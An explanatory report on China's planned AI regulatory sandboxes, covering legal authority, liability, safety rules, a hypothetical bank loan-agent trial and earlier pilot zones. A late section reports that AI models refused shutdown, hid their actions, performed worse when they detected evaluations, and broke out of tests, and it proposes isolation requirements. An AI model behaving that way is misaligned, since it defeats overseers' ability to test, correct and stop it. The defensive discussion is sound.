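The provision on fault could be more useful. Suppose the company follows a trial plan that the regulator approved and a doctor signs every report, but the software still makes an error nobody could have foreseen. The plan and the trial records would help the company show it was not at fault. A sandbox could give some legal protection without waiving any rules, although the company would still have to persuade the officials handling its case.

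After a six-month trial, the company could wait years to be sure that officials would not penalise it for something it did in the first week. Ningxia's rules, which follow the national law on this point, rule out a penalty if the authorities fail to discover a violation within two years, or within five years if the violation harms life, health or financial security.

### Waiving a ministry's own rule

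The National People's Congress's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) determines who can make each kind of rule and which rules prevail when they conflict. Under Article 91, ministries and commissions make rules within their areas of authority to carry out laws and State Council decisions. A ministry that wrote a rule can generally amend it or add an exception for trials. But the article forbids ministries from using their rules to reduce their own statutory duties. If a law requires a ministry to check a product before sale, the ministry can change how it does the check but can't abolish it.

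The State Administration for Market Regulation's sandbox for boilers, lifts and other special equipment is an example of what a ministry can do. According to its *市场监管总局关于试行特种设备安全沙盒监管制度的通告* (2025), the sandbox covers equipment whose new materials, technology or processes don't match the safety specifications, as well as equipment with features that the specifications don't address and that could seriously affect safety. The manufacturer builds the equipment and tests it in real conditions, for a set time and at a set place, before it goes on the market.

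The administration could do this without new legislation because the Special Equipment Safety Law already allows approval of equipment that departs from the specifications. The sandbox adds a supervised trial to that approval. An AI regulator would need to look for a similar provision in the laws it enforces. Without one, it could relax only the requirements it had added itself.

### Suspending a law or a State Council regulation

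Article 16 of the Legislation Law covers requirements set by the legislature. It allows the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee to authorise temporarily adjusting or suspending some provisions of a law where reform and development require it. The decision must concern specific matters and set a period and scope. If the change works in practice, the legislature is supposed to amend the law promptly. If the time is not yet right for an amendment, it can extend the trial or restore the old provisions.

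Drug regulation went through this whole sequence. In 2015, the Standing Committee authorised a three-year trial in ten provinces and cities that let research institutions hold the marketing approval for a drug without manufacturing it themselves. It extended the trial by a year in 2018 and wrote the arrangement into the Drug Administration Law in 2019. The Standing Committee has also used temporary adjustments outside business regulation, as in February 2023, when it changed how parts of the Criminal Procedure Law apply to the armed forces in wartime.

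Article 79 gives the State Council a similar power over its own administrative regulations. If the X-ray company's registration duty comes from one of these regulations, the State Council could suspend that duty for a set period in certain places, such as the cities where the three hospitals are, without needing the legislature's approval.

It would be odd for the State Council or the Standing Committee to suspend legal provisions for a single company. A more practical decision would cover a class of trials, such as tests of diagnostic software in approved hospitals, and let the health authorities choose the participants. Someone would first have to list the provisions to suspend.

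### Why the NDRC needs other authorities

Many authorities regulate AI companies, and which ones matter depends on the product. The table lists the main ones, each with an example of a requirement a company might ask it to relax.

| Authority | Area | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Online content, algorithms, generative AI | Security assessment and algorithm filing for a public chatbot |
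| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Manufacturing, telecoms, vehicles | Approval of a self-driving car model |
| State Administration for Market Regulation | Product quality, advertising, special equipment | A technical specification that doesn't fit a new machine |
| National Medical Products Administration and National Health Commission | Medical devices; hospitals | Registration of diagnostic software; a doctor's signature on reports |
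| Central bank, financial regulator and securities regulator | Payments, lending, insurance, investment | A licence for an AI investment adviser |

The NDRC can't relax any of these by itself. Article 91 of the Legislation Law confines each ministry to its own area, and under Article 102 the rules of different ministries have equal authority. An NDRC rule excusing chatbots in a sandbox from security assessment would therefore not override the CAC's rule requiring one. Where a matter falls to several ministries, Article 92 allows them to issue a joint rule or ask the State Council for a regulation.

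Seven bodies, including the CAC and the NDRC, jointly issued the interim measures on generative AI services in 2023, and they could add a sandbox clause to those measures. The NDRC would have a say as one of the seven, but it would need the CAC's support because the CAC does most of the enforcement. This may be why Wang promised to "support" building sandboxes but did not say that the NDRC would run them. The commission can offer money, computing power and a place in national plans, and it can convene the ministries.

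### What a city or province can put into law

Provinces and larger cities can pass local regulations, but these must not contradict national laws or State Council regulations. They may act first on most subjects that the national government has not regulated. 新华日报's *“词元”首次写入江苏省地方性法规* (2026) reports that Jiangsu did this with its AI bill, borrowing from Shanghai and Shenzhen to define the AI industry because there was no national law. Under Article 82 of the Legislation Law, local provisions that contradict a national law become void when that law takes effect. A company halfway through a local trial could then lose the legal basis for it, unless the national law protected existing trials.

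Shenzhen and Shanghai passed the first local AI ordinances in 2022. Shenzhen's *深圳经济特区人工智能产业促进条例* allows companies to test and pilot low-risk AI products that have no national or local standard but meet advanced international ones. Shanghai's *上海市促进人工智能产业发展条例* calls for exploring sandbox supervision and lets city departments list minor violations that they will not punish, which the Administrative Penalty Law already permits.

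The opening article of Shanghai's ordinance bases it on national laws and administrative regulations, while Shenzhen's cites the "basic principles" (基本原则) of those laws and regulations. This difference could matter a great deal to a sandbox, because Shenzhen made its ordinance as a special economic zone. Under Articles 84 and 101 of the Legislation Law, an authorised zone can adapt national laws and regulations, and its version prevails inside the zone. Shenzhen could therefore write a real exemption into a sandbox, while most cities could only interpret the existing rule generously. Shanghai has a comparable power, but only for its Pudong district. A product that depended on such an exemption would lose it outside the zone or district.

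瞭望's survey describes the 2022 ordinances as aimed mainly at getting the industry started. They also sorted AI by risk, with high-risk uses assessed before launch and others subject to disclosure beforehand and control afterwards. The 2026 drafts keep this approach. The limited-trial clauses in the Nanjing and Hangzhou drafts go further. In 瞭望's paraphrase, they provide for "pilot verification within a limited scope" (在限定范围内开展试点验证) of new technologies and business models, but the paraphrase doesn't mention any requirement that participants would be exempt from.

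The survey lists no such clause in either the Guangdong provincial draft or Guangzhou's own draft. Guangzhou's August text calls for tolerant, prudent and graded supervision of new AI products, but it forbids the use of AI in self-driving cars or medical assistance without an effective way for people to intervene. The X-ray company could not ask to drop the doctor's signature in Guangzhou unless it had another safeguard.

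Article 81 gives Nanjing and Hangzhou power over matters such as urban and rural development and management, the environment, historic preservation and community governance. AI does not fit easily into that list, so the cities must be reading "development and management" broadly. Their provincial legislatures check that city regulations are legal before they take effect, which gives a company some assurance that a trial clause will survive a challenge.

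Hangzhou's draft is bolder. According to 每日商报's *首次将“开源开放”设为独立章节 杭州“AI新规”请你来提意见* (2026), it proposes flexible supervision that would moderately widen the fair use of copyrighted training data while protecting lawful rights. Copyright is national law, so Hangzhou can't take away an author's right to sue. The city could help AI developers by telling its own inspectors to be lenient, but a court in Beijing would not have to follow Hangzhou's view of fair use.

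### What legal scholars propose

In *Construction of Regulatory Sandbox for Generative AI*, Luo and Hong describe two quick ways to set up a sandbox. The State Council or ministries could authorise it in a policy document and leave local governments to refine it, or the ministries could add it to the interim measures on generative AI. Luo and Hong regard both as stopgaps and prefer a decision by the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee, or a chapter in a national AI law, because these would give the sandbox legal force.

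They also want clear exemptions that depend on the trial's length, setting and type of user. In the X-ray example, a tool that only specialists use could get a broader exemption than one that patients consult at home. A company leaving the sandbox would have to deal properly with the personal data it had collected, and would write an exit report with the regulator.

Scholars have also drafted complete national AI laws. A research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences produced a model law, available in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), and in October 2026 Caixin reported a rival proposal from Zhejiang University. These drafts have no legal force, but China still has no national AI statute, and they could influence a future one.

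张广伟 (2024), in *欧盟人工智能监管沙盒制度的功能、局限及其启示*, drew lessons for China from the EU's AI Act. He recommends setting sandbox aims industry by industry, which is close to what Wang later announced, and making clear who is responsible for what. He also criticizes the EU scheme for giving participants no grounds for reducing their liability when they harm somebody. 徐磊, in *实验主义治理*, proposes governing AI by experiment, with exemption from responsibility (责任豁免) alongside risk management and the protection of rights. Both want companies to be less afraid of experimenting, but if a company doesn't pay for the harm it causes, the injured person bears the cost unless somebody else covers it.

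### Who pays when a trial harms somebody

Under current law, a company in a sandbox owes compensation on the same terms as any other. Article 11 of the Legislation Law reserves the basic civil system for national law, so a ministry or city can't cancel an injured patient's claim. Under Article 8 of the Administrative Penalty Law (中华人民共和国行政处罚法; Article 7 in the 2017 version), a company that has been punished for a violation must still compensate the people it harmed. Officials also can't substitute a fine for criminal prosecution.

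Suppose the X-ray software misses a tumour because of a defect, and the patient's treatment starts a year late. Under Article 1223 of the Civil Code, a patient harmed by a defective medical device can claim from either the manufacturer or the hospital. If the hospital pays, it can recover the money from the manufacturer responsible. The patient would have to prove that the software was defective and that the delay caused harm, which could be difficult if the doctor who signed the report also missed the tumour. A consent form wouldn't protect the manufacturer, because Article 506 voids contract terms that exclude liability for personal injury.

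Other cases are less clear. If an AI travel agent built on one company's model books the wrong flight through another company's app, the customer may not know whom to sue. The experts and legislators whom 瞭望 interviewed want national law to establish that AI has no legal personality and that people bear the responsibility, and to divide that responsibility among providers, deployers and users. A sandbox agreement would bind only those who signed it, but it could make a start by requiring insurance and naming the company that pays first, so that an injured customer would know where to send the claim.

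Error tolerance protects officials and companies in different ways, but neither protection reduces what a victim can claim. For officials, it mainly concerns discipline. In a 2018 opinion, the Communist Party told those judging officials to distinguish mistakes made through inexperience in pilot reforms from deliberate violations. Drafts in Nanjing, Xiamen and Hangzhou apply this principle to government investment funds, according to 瞭望, so that a failed investment in an AI company need not count against the people who made it. For companies, error tolerance has legal effect mostly through the Administrative Penalty Law's limits on punishment.

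Officials have reason to be wary of leniency. Under the Administrative Penalty Law, they can be disciplined if they fail to punish a violation they should have punished and harm results, and a phrase from a press conference would give them little protection.

### Is it only a promise of leniency?

If no legislature or ministry has changed a rule, a sceptic could say that a sandbox is just a promise not to punish. That promise is fragile because a new director may see the trial differently, and an authority that never joined the trial has no reason to honour the promise. If the promise were broken, a company that had spent a year building its business around it would have little to rely on in court.

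The objection is strongest when the law forbids what a company wants to do. If diagnostic software must be registered before sale, advice cannot make an unregistered product lawful. The objection is weaker when officials already have discretion. Article 33 obliges them to leave some violations unpunished, and the Special Equipment Safety Law already provided for approving unusual machines. In these cases, a sandbox can set out in writing how officials will use their existing powers, so that companies can plan accordingly.

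Guidance without a waiver may be enough when the obstacle is uncertainty. E-Town's performers had no procedure to follow, and the companies valued having one even though it brought more supervision. Regulators can also benefit without granting a waiver. *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that sandboxes can help regulators find risks early and refine requirements before applying them widely.

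So the reply works for a robot band but mostly fails for unregistered diagnostic software. A careful applicant would ask the regulator to list in the trial agreement the provisions it is waiving, its legal basis for waiving them, and the other authorities that have agreed. If the regulator is waiving nothing, the company can still decide that the advice is worth having, but it should budget for full compliance.

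## How the sandboxes would fit with the new safety rules

Full compliance will probably take more work once China puts in place the comprehensive AI law, safety standards and wider reporting that Wang promised alongside the sandboxes. Until then, a sandbox would run mainly under existing rules.

### The rules Wang promised

China had no single national AI law on 4 November 2026, according to Caixin. At the legislature's annual session in March, justice minister He Rong (贺荣) said the government would speed up research on AI legislation this year. The State Council's 2026 legislative plan also called for faster progress, according to *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, a China Policy briefing on recent AI policy. The plan covers a law for the healthy development of AI and legislation on key uses and on shared elements such as data, computing power and algorithms.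 Wang repeated most of this in November, confirming the plan but adding little about its timing.

Wang gave no date for a draft. A bill normally has three readings in the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, so a six-month trial could finish before the law passes.

The comprehensive law would provide the main framework, the "four beams and eight pillars" (四梁八柱) in Wang's phrase, and narrower laws would fill in the rest. Wang Xinrui (王新锐), a lawyer whom China Policy quotes, thinks "small-incision" laws can deal with typical risks while AI products are still changing quickly. MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* reports that Wang Hongyu, a senior legislative official, has also signalled a tailored approach. If this view prevails, the comprehensive law might only briefly authorise sandboxes and leave their terms to the rules for each field.

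The safety standards would cover an AI system from development to retirement. For the X-ray software, they might set requirements for the training scans, for tests before hospitals use it, for checks after each monthly update, and for patients' records once the company withdraws it. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that by September 2025 China had already issued 30 national AI standards and was speeding up work on another 84.

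Wang did not say whether the new standards would be mandatory. Many Chinese standards are recommendations that companies can ignore unless a law, contract or regulator requires compliance. Companies in a sandbox would not need an exemption from a voluntary standard, although a regulator could still agree to accept different evidence of safety.

Wang gave no interval for the promised periodic reviews of the rules and did not say who would carry them out.

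Finally, 每日经济新闻 reports that the government will push companies to disclose safety risks promptly and to report incidents and vulnerabilities on their own initiative. In the X-ray example, the company might disclose that its software is less accurate on scans from older machines. A vulnerability could be a flaw that lets an outsider alter the X-ray reports, and an incident could be a run of missed tumours after an update. Wang did not say who would receive the companies' reports, when they would be due, or whether companies would be penalised for not reporting.

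Existing rules require reports of some cybersecurity incidents. A run of missed tumours might not count as one, since it involves no security breach. A sandbox agreement could close this gap for its participants by defining an incident and setting a reporting deadline, well before a national rule does. It could also limit error tolerance to incidents that the company reports itself, because a company might otherwise reasonably keep quiet.

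### Time, advice or a trial

Wang offered companies transition periods, compliance guidance and sandboxes in almost the same breath, but they solve different problems.

A transition period delays the start of a duty for every company until a known date, without conditions. Its length has varied a lot. Companies had more than five months to prepare for the rules on labelling AI-generated content, which were issued in March 2025 and took effect that September. They had about three months in 2026 for the rules on human-like AI services. They had no time to prepare for the AI ethics review measures, which ten departments issued and put into force on 2 April 2026, according to the law firm Han Kun's *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (2026).

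Compliance guidance helps a company that is willing to comply but doesn't know what officials expect, without changing the duty or the date. At the same press conference, Luan Jie (栾婕) of the National Data Administration promised guidelines on anonymising data and circulating it lawfully, according to the Shanghai news outlet The Paper (澎湃新闻, 2026). She also promised to explore a new way of governing data security when AI systems use data, which would leave room for compliant innovation.

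A sandbox applies to one product in one setting. It takes far more of officials' time per company than a transition period or a guidance note, as E-Town's use of cameras and safety officers shows.

A sandbox is worth setting up when neither the company nor the officials know how to apply a rule, for example because nobody has worked out how often to retest software that changes every month. If a company needs four months to add labels to its images, a transition period is enough. If it doesn't know whether an X-ray report needs a label, an official can tell it. CIPL's *Learning from Practice* (2025), a think tank's guide to designing sandboxes, similarly treats them as one of several tools and identifies cases where others are more appropriate.

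### Duties already in force

A sandbox participant would already face several sets of rules, and the first question about each is whether it covers the product at all.

The oldest rules cover algorithms and generated content. Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026) traces the filing duty to the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which require a provider to file any algorithm that could influence public opinion or mobilise people and to carry out a safety assessment. The same rules forbid using a consumer's preferences or habits to impose unreasonable differences in price or other terms. The 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply similar filing and assessment duties to public chatbots with that kind of influence, but do not cover tools that a company uses only internally.

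Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video that could mislead people. HSF Kramer explains that providers must add both a label users can see and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms that distribute the content have to check for labels. There seems to be little reason for a sandbox to relax this duty, since labels take little effort to add and people in a trial have as much reason as anyone to know that content is AI-generated.

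The interim measures on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, cover AI that imitates a person's character and way of talking in order to maintain an emotional relationship with users. They exclude customer service, work assistants and educational tools that involve no continuing emotional interaction, as Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes.

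The Japanese law firm City-Yuwa has published a full translation of the final measures (2026). The measures require providers to tell users that they are talking to AI and to remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use. Providers may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors. They must assess safety before launch, after a major technical change, and when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. They must send each assessment report to the provincial cyberspace office. If a provider's violation harms someone's life or health, the fine can reach 200,000 yuan.

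Under Article 28 of the final measures, the CAC and other departments will guide the building of an "AI sandbox safety service platform" and encourage providers to connect to it for innovation and security testing. Connecting is voluntary, and the article doesn't relax any duty. A platform to which companies "connect" sounds more like a technical sandbox than a supervised trial with real users. The NDRC was one of the five bodies that issued the measures, so it had already backed one kind of AI sandbox seven months before Wang spoke.

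A companion app could still benefit from a test on the platform. Its launch assessment must cover how well it recognises a user in crisis and gets them help, and the test could provide evidence of that without putting a suicidal user at risk. Article 28 does not guarantee that officials will accept such evidence.

In May 2026, the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry issued opinions on AI agents, which are systems that can plan and carry out tasks with some independence. China Policy's summary lists three levels of decision: those that only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make alone. The user has the right to know what the agent is doing and keeps the final say, and the agent must not exceed its authorisation. Finance is one of 19 suggested areas of use. The opinions are a policy document, so departing from them doesn't in itself break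 a law, but regulators could easily write the three levels into a trial agreement.

The National Financial Regulatory Administration followed in June with guidelines for banks and insurers. China Daily (2026) reports that they call for stronger risk-based management of AI. 人民网 (2026), the People's Daily website, adds that institutions should manage AI applications throughout their life, tighten controls on admitting high-risk uses, and protect data and personal information. Financial AI therefore already has a version of the lifecycle approach that Wang promised for AI in general.

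### What Framework 3.0 can require

The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 is the newest of these documents and has the least legal force. Wen Yuheng, the legal scholar whom 瞭望 also interviewed, said in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that it is not mandatory but serves as a benchmark that regulators may follow when they supervise AI products. A company could not be fined simply for ignoring the framework, but if it later had an accident, it might have to explain why it had ignored well-known official advice.

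*AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) came out on 14 September 2026. TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee, wrote it with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance. Its first principle supports sandbox supervision as a way to give new technology room for error. It also sets a safety floor, calling for prompt action against risks to the public's rights and interests, national security or human survival. Another section covers building a "flexible, dynamic, and controllable" regulatory sandbox mechanism.

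TC260 can also turn its advice into standards. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call it China's most influential AI standards body and describe the previous version of the framework as a standards roadmap. A sandbox that follows version 3.0 would probably prepare its participants for standards that TC260 has not yet written.

### A hypothetical trial: an AI agent for loans

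Suppose a bank wants to test an AI agent that helps decide personal loans. The agent reads each application, collects the applicant's account records, and recommends whether to lend and how much, but a loan officer makes the decision. The financial regulator agrees to a six-month trial in two branches, with no loan above 100,000 yuan. This example is invented, and the treatment of each duty below is inferred from the existing rules.

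Three more sources of obligations matter here. First, the financial regulator's data security measures require banks and insurers to obtain informed consent, limit personal data to the minimum necessary, and have procedures for responding to data incidents and reporting them. Second, Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law lets people ask for an explanation of an automated decision that significantly affects them, and refuse a decision made by automated means alone. The third source is the central bank's recommended 2021 standard for evaluating AI algorithms in finance, *人工智能算法金融应用评价规范*.

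| Duty | Likely treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Consent and minimum data collection | Stays | National law protects applicants, who are real people with real records |
| Explanation, and refusal of a fully automated decision | Stays | National law; a wrong refusal hurts as much in a trial |
| No unreasonable differences in loan terms | Stays | The trial should measure this, so waiving it would defeat the purpose |
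| Admission control for high-risk uses | Stays, perhaps in a new form | The sandbox's own entry review could do the same job |
| Human final say and limits on the agent's authority | Stays as a trial condition | The agent opinions are not law, but the regulator can put them in the agreement |
| Ethics review | Stays if the project needs one | Ten departments issued the measures, and the financial regulator can't excuse the bank alone |
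| Generative AI filing and safety assessment | Probably doesn't apply | Only staff use the agent; a public chatbot could be different, and the CAC would decide |
| Content labelling | Stays for anything covered that reaches customers | The duty is cheap to meet |
| Human-like services measures | Don't apply | The agent has no continuing emotional relationship with anyone |
| Evaluation under the 2021 standard | Open to relief | The standard is a recommendation and predates this kind of agent |
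| Fresh review after each model update | Open to relief, if the regulator set the requirement | The agreement could allow small updates within tested limits |
| Any lifecycle standard issued during the trial | Could be delayed | A transition period could run until the trial ends |
| Incident reporting | Stays, and may become stricter | The regulator needs the reports to know when to stop |

In a sandbox, the bank might avoid a review after every small update and avoid changing its system halfway through to meet a new standard, but it would keep nearly all of its duties towards applicants. The main attraction would be knowing in advance which evidence the regulator will accept, though a bank can already try to find that out through the central bank's financial technology trials.

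The three levels in the agent opinions would still need interpretation. The agent could probably calculate an applicant's debts on its own, but might need authorisation to request more records from another institution. A person should make any decision to refuse the loan. The opinions protect the "user's" final say, but the user is presumably the loan officer, because the officer operates the agent, so the applicant has to rely on the Personal Information Protection Law.

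Even that protection could become weak. If the officer accepts 99 out of 100 recommendations after ten seconds each, the agent is in practice making nearly all the decisions, even though a person formally makes them. The trial agreement could require the bank to record how long officers take and how often they disagree with the agent, and to insert some deliberately wrong recommendations to test whether officers catch them before the money goes out.

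### How results could reach the standards

Suppose the trial finds that the agent wrongly recommends refusing many applicants with irregular incomes, such as delivery drivers. The bank can correct its own system, but other banks may be about to buy similar agents, so the finding is more valuable if it also reaches the people who write standards.

Experts on Framework 3.0 have described most of the necessary steps, though not for this purpose. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun (李阳春) of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes tests that change with the technology and its setting. He also describes assessment that combines a company's own checks, third-party verification, and spot checks by regulators. Tang Ning (唐宁), of a cybersecurity industry alliance, wants industry bodies to publish case collections, share incident information, and bring users and security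 companies together to write standards. These would begin as group standards, which an association adopts for its members, and some could later become industry or national standards.

For the loan agent, the bank would report the error rate for each type of income, and an independent tester would repeat the measurement on data the bank had not chosen. A banking association could then write a test for irregular incomes. If several banks found the test useful, the central bank could add it to its 2021 standard. Officials could consider such changes during Wang's periodic reviews, and could also remove an existing requirement if the same evidence showed that it detected no problems.

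An official from a CAC technical centre told the same outlet that China still needs regular professional testing for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components, and weak safety guardrails. Regulators could try out these tests in a sandbox before requiring them of everyone.

The companies that run trials may also help to write the standards. Two large state banks, ICBC and the Agricultural Bank of China, helped write TC260's draft guide to safe AI applications (2026), as did Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and Ant. Banks' experience is useful for writing banking standards, but a large bank could sincerely recommend a test that it has already passed and that a small competitor can't afford. Publishing the trial data would let outsiders judge whether the test is necessary, although banks would probably object that this would reveal how they lend.

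### Models that a trial agreement cannot contain

The loan trial's two-branch limit and 100,000 yuan cap keep possible losses fairly small, as long as the agent only recommends loans. Limiting exposure in this way would not be enough for a model that can attack computer systems. Such a model could do great damage with a single user, or with none, if it reached the internet during a test.

TC260's Framework 3.0 describes models that refused to shut down, hid what they had done, or deliberately performed worse when they detected an evaluation.

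A regulatory sandbox could not have stopped the AI companies' models that broke out of their tests in 2026, since a trial agreement sets legal conditions that bind the company but not the model. The agreement can only require the company to build a technical sandbox and let someone check it. Framework 3.0 uses the same Chinese word, 沙箱, for both sandbox supervision and software isolation (Wang used 沙盒), so a reader could easily think that the supervision provides the isolation.

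A useful isolation standard would have to be specific. It might require that the test machine has no route to outside networks and holds no working passwords, that the model can't alter its own logs, and that staff can cut the power from outside the system. It should also require a skilled team to attack the isolation before the test begins, because a well-designed barrier may still be misconfigured. TC260 lists weak isolation, weak limits on the model's behaviour and weak real-time monitoring among the conditions that can turn a model's faulty reasoning into real operations. Such requirements would fit well in the lifecycle standards that Wang promised.

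Deliberate underperformance is also a problem for deciding when a product can leave the sandbox. A regulator normally learns something about a product from six months without incidents. The regulator learns much less if the model can detect a trial and behave differently in it, and extending the same trial may not help.

For these reasons, a new and highly capable model should probably pass tests in strict isolation before anyone considers it for a regulatory sandbox. The regulatory trial can then examine a particular use, such as lending, with the model's access limited to what that use requires. Tolerating errors makes sense for decisions that can be reversed, such as a bank's decision on a loan, but not for harms such as an attack on a power grid. The safety floor in Framework 3.0 supports this limit, although a trial agreement would have to make it binding.

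### Weaker rules or workable ones

Critics of sandboxes can point out that China's AI rules are new. The human-like services measures had been in force for less than four months when Wang spoke. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement has intensified this year, driven by labelling and new rules for particular sectors. Companies are only now learning that they have to comply, and many exceptions could lead them to ask for relief first.

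The Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* describes sandboxes as usually combining oversight with reduced enforcement. The SANDBOX Act, a bill in the US Senate, would let companies apply for two-year waivers, renewable up to four times, according to the Cato Institute's *AI sandbox*. If each renewal also lasted two years, a company could be exempt from a rule for ten years.

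The opposing argument starts from regulators' inexperience with new products. *“沙盒监管”、触发式监管* (2026), in the state magazine 半月谈, describes a trap in which strict regulation suffocates an industry and loose regulation lets it get out of control (严管窒息，松管失控). A rule that no bank can follow doesn't protect borrowers for long, because banks will either abandon useful products or comply only on paper. A trial can show that a rule is unworkable while it is still easy to change.

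The loan example favours the second view only because of which duties the regulator relaxed. Accepting a different evaluation method puts applicants at little risk, provided the method is at least as demanding. Waiving consent or the right to an explanation would put them at much greater risk and teach the regulator little about how to protect them. So far, the Chinese documents are closer to the cautious version. Article 28 provides a testing platform without regulatory relief, and Framework 3.0 allows room for error but sets a minimum level of safety.

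The critics' worry about timing is harder to answer. If sandboxes open years before the comprehensive law arrives, dozens of companies may by then have built their businesses around temporary terms and lobby to keep them. Regulators could reduce this risk by publishing an end date for each relaxation, after which the ordinary duty would apply again even if the company's application for an extension was still pending.

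## Earlier Chinese pilots: AI zones, finance and cars

Most of China's earlier AI pilots did not relax any legal duties, so no one had to decide when the ordinary rules would apply again. Since 2019, the science and industry ministries have set up AI pilot zones in about 20 cities. More recently, the NDRC has set up application pilot bases, where an industry can test AI before full use. These schemes mainly provide money, data, computing power and customers. The pilots run by bank and car regulators are closer precedents for a regulatory sandbox.

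### The AI pilot zones

The Ministry of Science and Technology created its first AI pilot zone in Beijing in February 2019 and published the selection rules six months later. Its *Guidelines for National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zone* (2019) describe a zone as a place for technology demonstrations, policy tests and social experiments. For the social experiments, cities were supposed to keep long-term records of how AI affected people's behaviour, their incomes and the kinds of jobs available, to give officials evidence for governing.

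To qualify, a city needed AI research institutes, plenty of data, and good computing facilities. In principle it also needed a core AI industry worth more than 5 billion yuan and related industries worth more than 20 billion. The city wrote a plan, the province reviewed it, a panel of experts assessed it, and the ministry decided. The entry requirements favoured cities where AI was already doing well, which makes it hard to tell how much a zone contributed afterwards.

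CSET's *China Creates National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zones* counts seven zones created in 2019 and four more announced in March 2020. By the end of 2021 there were 18, close to the ministry's target of about 20 by 2023. All are cities except Deqing, a county in Zhejiang.

The guidelines promised the zones support through "policies and resources" and told local governments to invest more. Cities, not companies, applied for zone status, and companies in a zone were not entitled to any specific benefit. In 2022 the ministry offered more concrete support when it chose ten kinds of AI use to back, including automated driving, medical diagnosis, and uses in mines and courts. According to Xinhua's *科技部首批支持建设十个人工智能示范应用场景* (2022), the zones and local science departments nominated projects, and the ministry selected some and publicised those that met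 its standard. For the company with the X-ray software, selection might have brought publicity and a hospital willing to try the product, but the company would still have had to register the software before selling it.

The zones' "policy experiments" sound more like a sandbox, but the guidelines contain no clause that waives a legal duty. The guidelines list data protection, intellectual property, security management and taxation among the subjects for experiment. In its 2020 plan, Chongqing's municipal government promised to break down institutional barriers. A zone could propose policies for use elsewhere, and the ministry could recommend them nationwide.

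The Ministry of Science and Technology's revised *Guidelines for National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zone* (2020) kept the policy tests but put more weight on solving problems in AI research and commercialisation. The original guidelines required an annual report from each zone and an evaluation "in due course", but set no end date and no procedure for closing a zone that had achieved little.

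The industry ministry has its own AI application pilot zones (先导区), meant to get AI into use in industry. It started with Shanghai in 2019 and had approved 11 by autumn 2022. The ministry approves a zone by replying to the provincial government. The People's Government of Hunan Province's *MIIT Approves Changsha to Establish National AI Innovation and Application Pilot Zone* (2022) summarises one such reply, in which the ministry told Changsha to use its industrial base and build up its computing facilities.

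In December 2022, Nanjing's municipal government set targets for its zone to meet by 2025: five AI industrial parks, 100 leading companies and more than 50 billion yuan in revenue from the core AI industry. A city could meet all of these targets without learning how to supervise AI products. Nanjing also wanted "inclusive and prudent" policies and contests in which companies try to solve set problems.

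In 2026, the ministry chose the provinces with these zones to pilot AI ethics reviews. Companies there may therefore face a new procedure before their competitors elsewhere, though they might expect the opposite from a sandbox.

### The NDRC's application pilot bases

The Chinese name for these bases borrows the manufacturing term 中试, the stage between a laboratory prototype and full production. A chemical company, for example, makes a few tonnes of a product at this stage to see whether the process still works. AI companies have a similar problem. *走出实验室，AI如何落地千行百业* (Zhejiang Daily, 2026) describes a robotics start-up whose machine never failed to grasp an object in the laboratory but often missed on a real production line.

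Liu, in *Multiple regions across the country launch construction of national AI application pilot*, reported from an NDRC press conference in November 2025 that pilot bases in manufacturing, health care and transport had started that year. Xu Mengzhou and Pan Jiadong (2026), in *抓好AI应用中试基地建设*, a commentary for Economic Daily, also listed finance, energy and several narrower fields, such as robots and consumer devices. Zhejiang has six bases, for medicine, earth science, robots, geographic information, petrochemicals, and culture and tourism. Bases in Nanjing for metallurgy, Jinan for industrial software and Qingdao for home appliances bring the total to at least nine.

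The bases offer resources that a small company could hardly afford alone. The earth science base has gathered more than 2,000 datasets and converts geological maps and seismic records into a form that a model can learn from. The medical base runs an online catalogue of models, datasets and computing services that users can apply for. The robot base is trying to collect data cheaply by having cleaners wear head-mounted recorders while they work. In Jinan, according to GMT8 Press' *National artificial intelligence test base landed in Jinan* (2026), companies will share a simulation workshop instead of each building its own production line. Nanjing Daily's *国家人工智能应用中试基地（制造领域冶金方向）在南京启动* (2026) lists similar resources for steel: datasets, industry models, software tools and a place to verify them.

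The medical base would be very useful to the X-ray company. The base's evaluation laboratory is building a clinical validation centre, and nearly 300 senior doctors from 64 specialties are designing tests for it. They could find out whether the company's software is less accurate on older scanners or on certain groups of patients, but they could not authorise a hospital to use it. Zhejiang Daily's long article doesn't mention relief from any rule, and the people running the bases complained to its reporters about missing standards, not strict ones. Li Xingteng (李兴腾), who heads the robot base, said the industry lacks common interfaces and a complete testing system.

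The customers want evidence just as much. A manager at the petrochemical base said that companies want to use AI but don't dare to, because a wrong decision on a hot, high-pressure production line could be disastrous. The base tests models in working plants, with people controlling the final step. Because companies are also reluctant to hand over data, a plant that opens its data for joint training shares the rights to the resulting model and receives part of the income from it.

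Xu and Pan think that several of the bases have similar functions, that their operating arrangements are incomplete, and that it is unclear how they will earn money. They trace these problems to weak links with industry and advise regions with few potential users to rely on a neighbour's base, which seems sensible given the cost of the equipment. In Zhejiang, managers are trying outside investment and selling models and hardware together. Staff at a base that depends on sales to the companies it tests could find it awkward to fail their products, so relying on its results without checks would be risky for a regulator.

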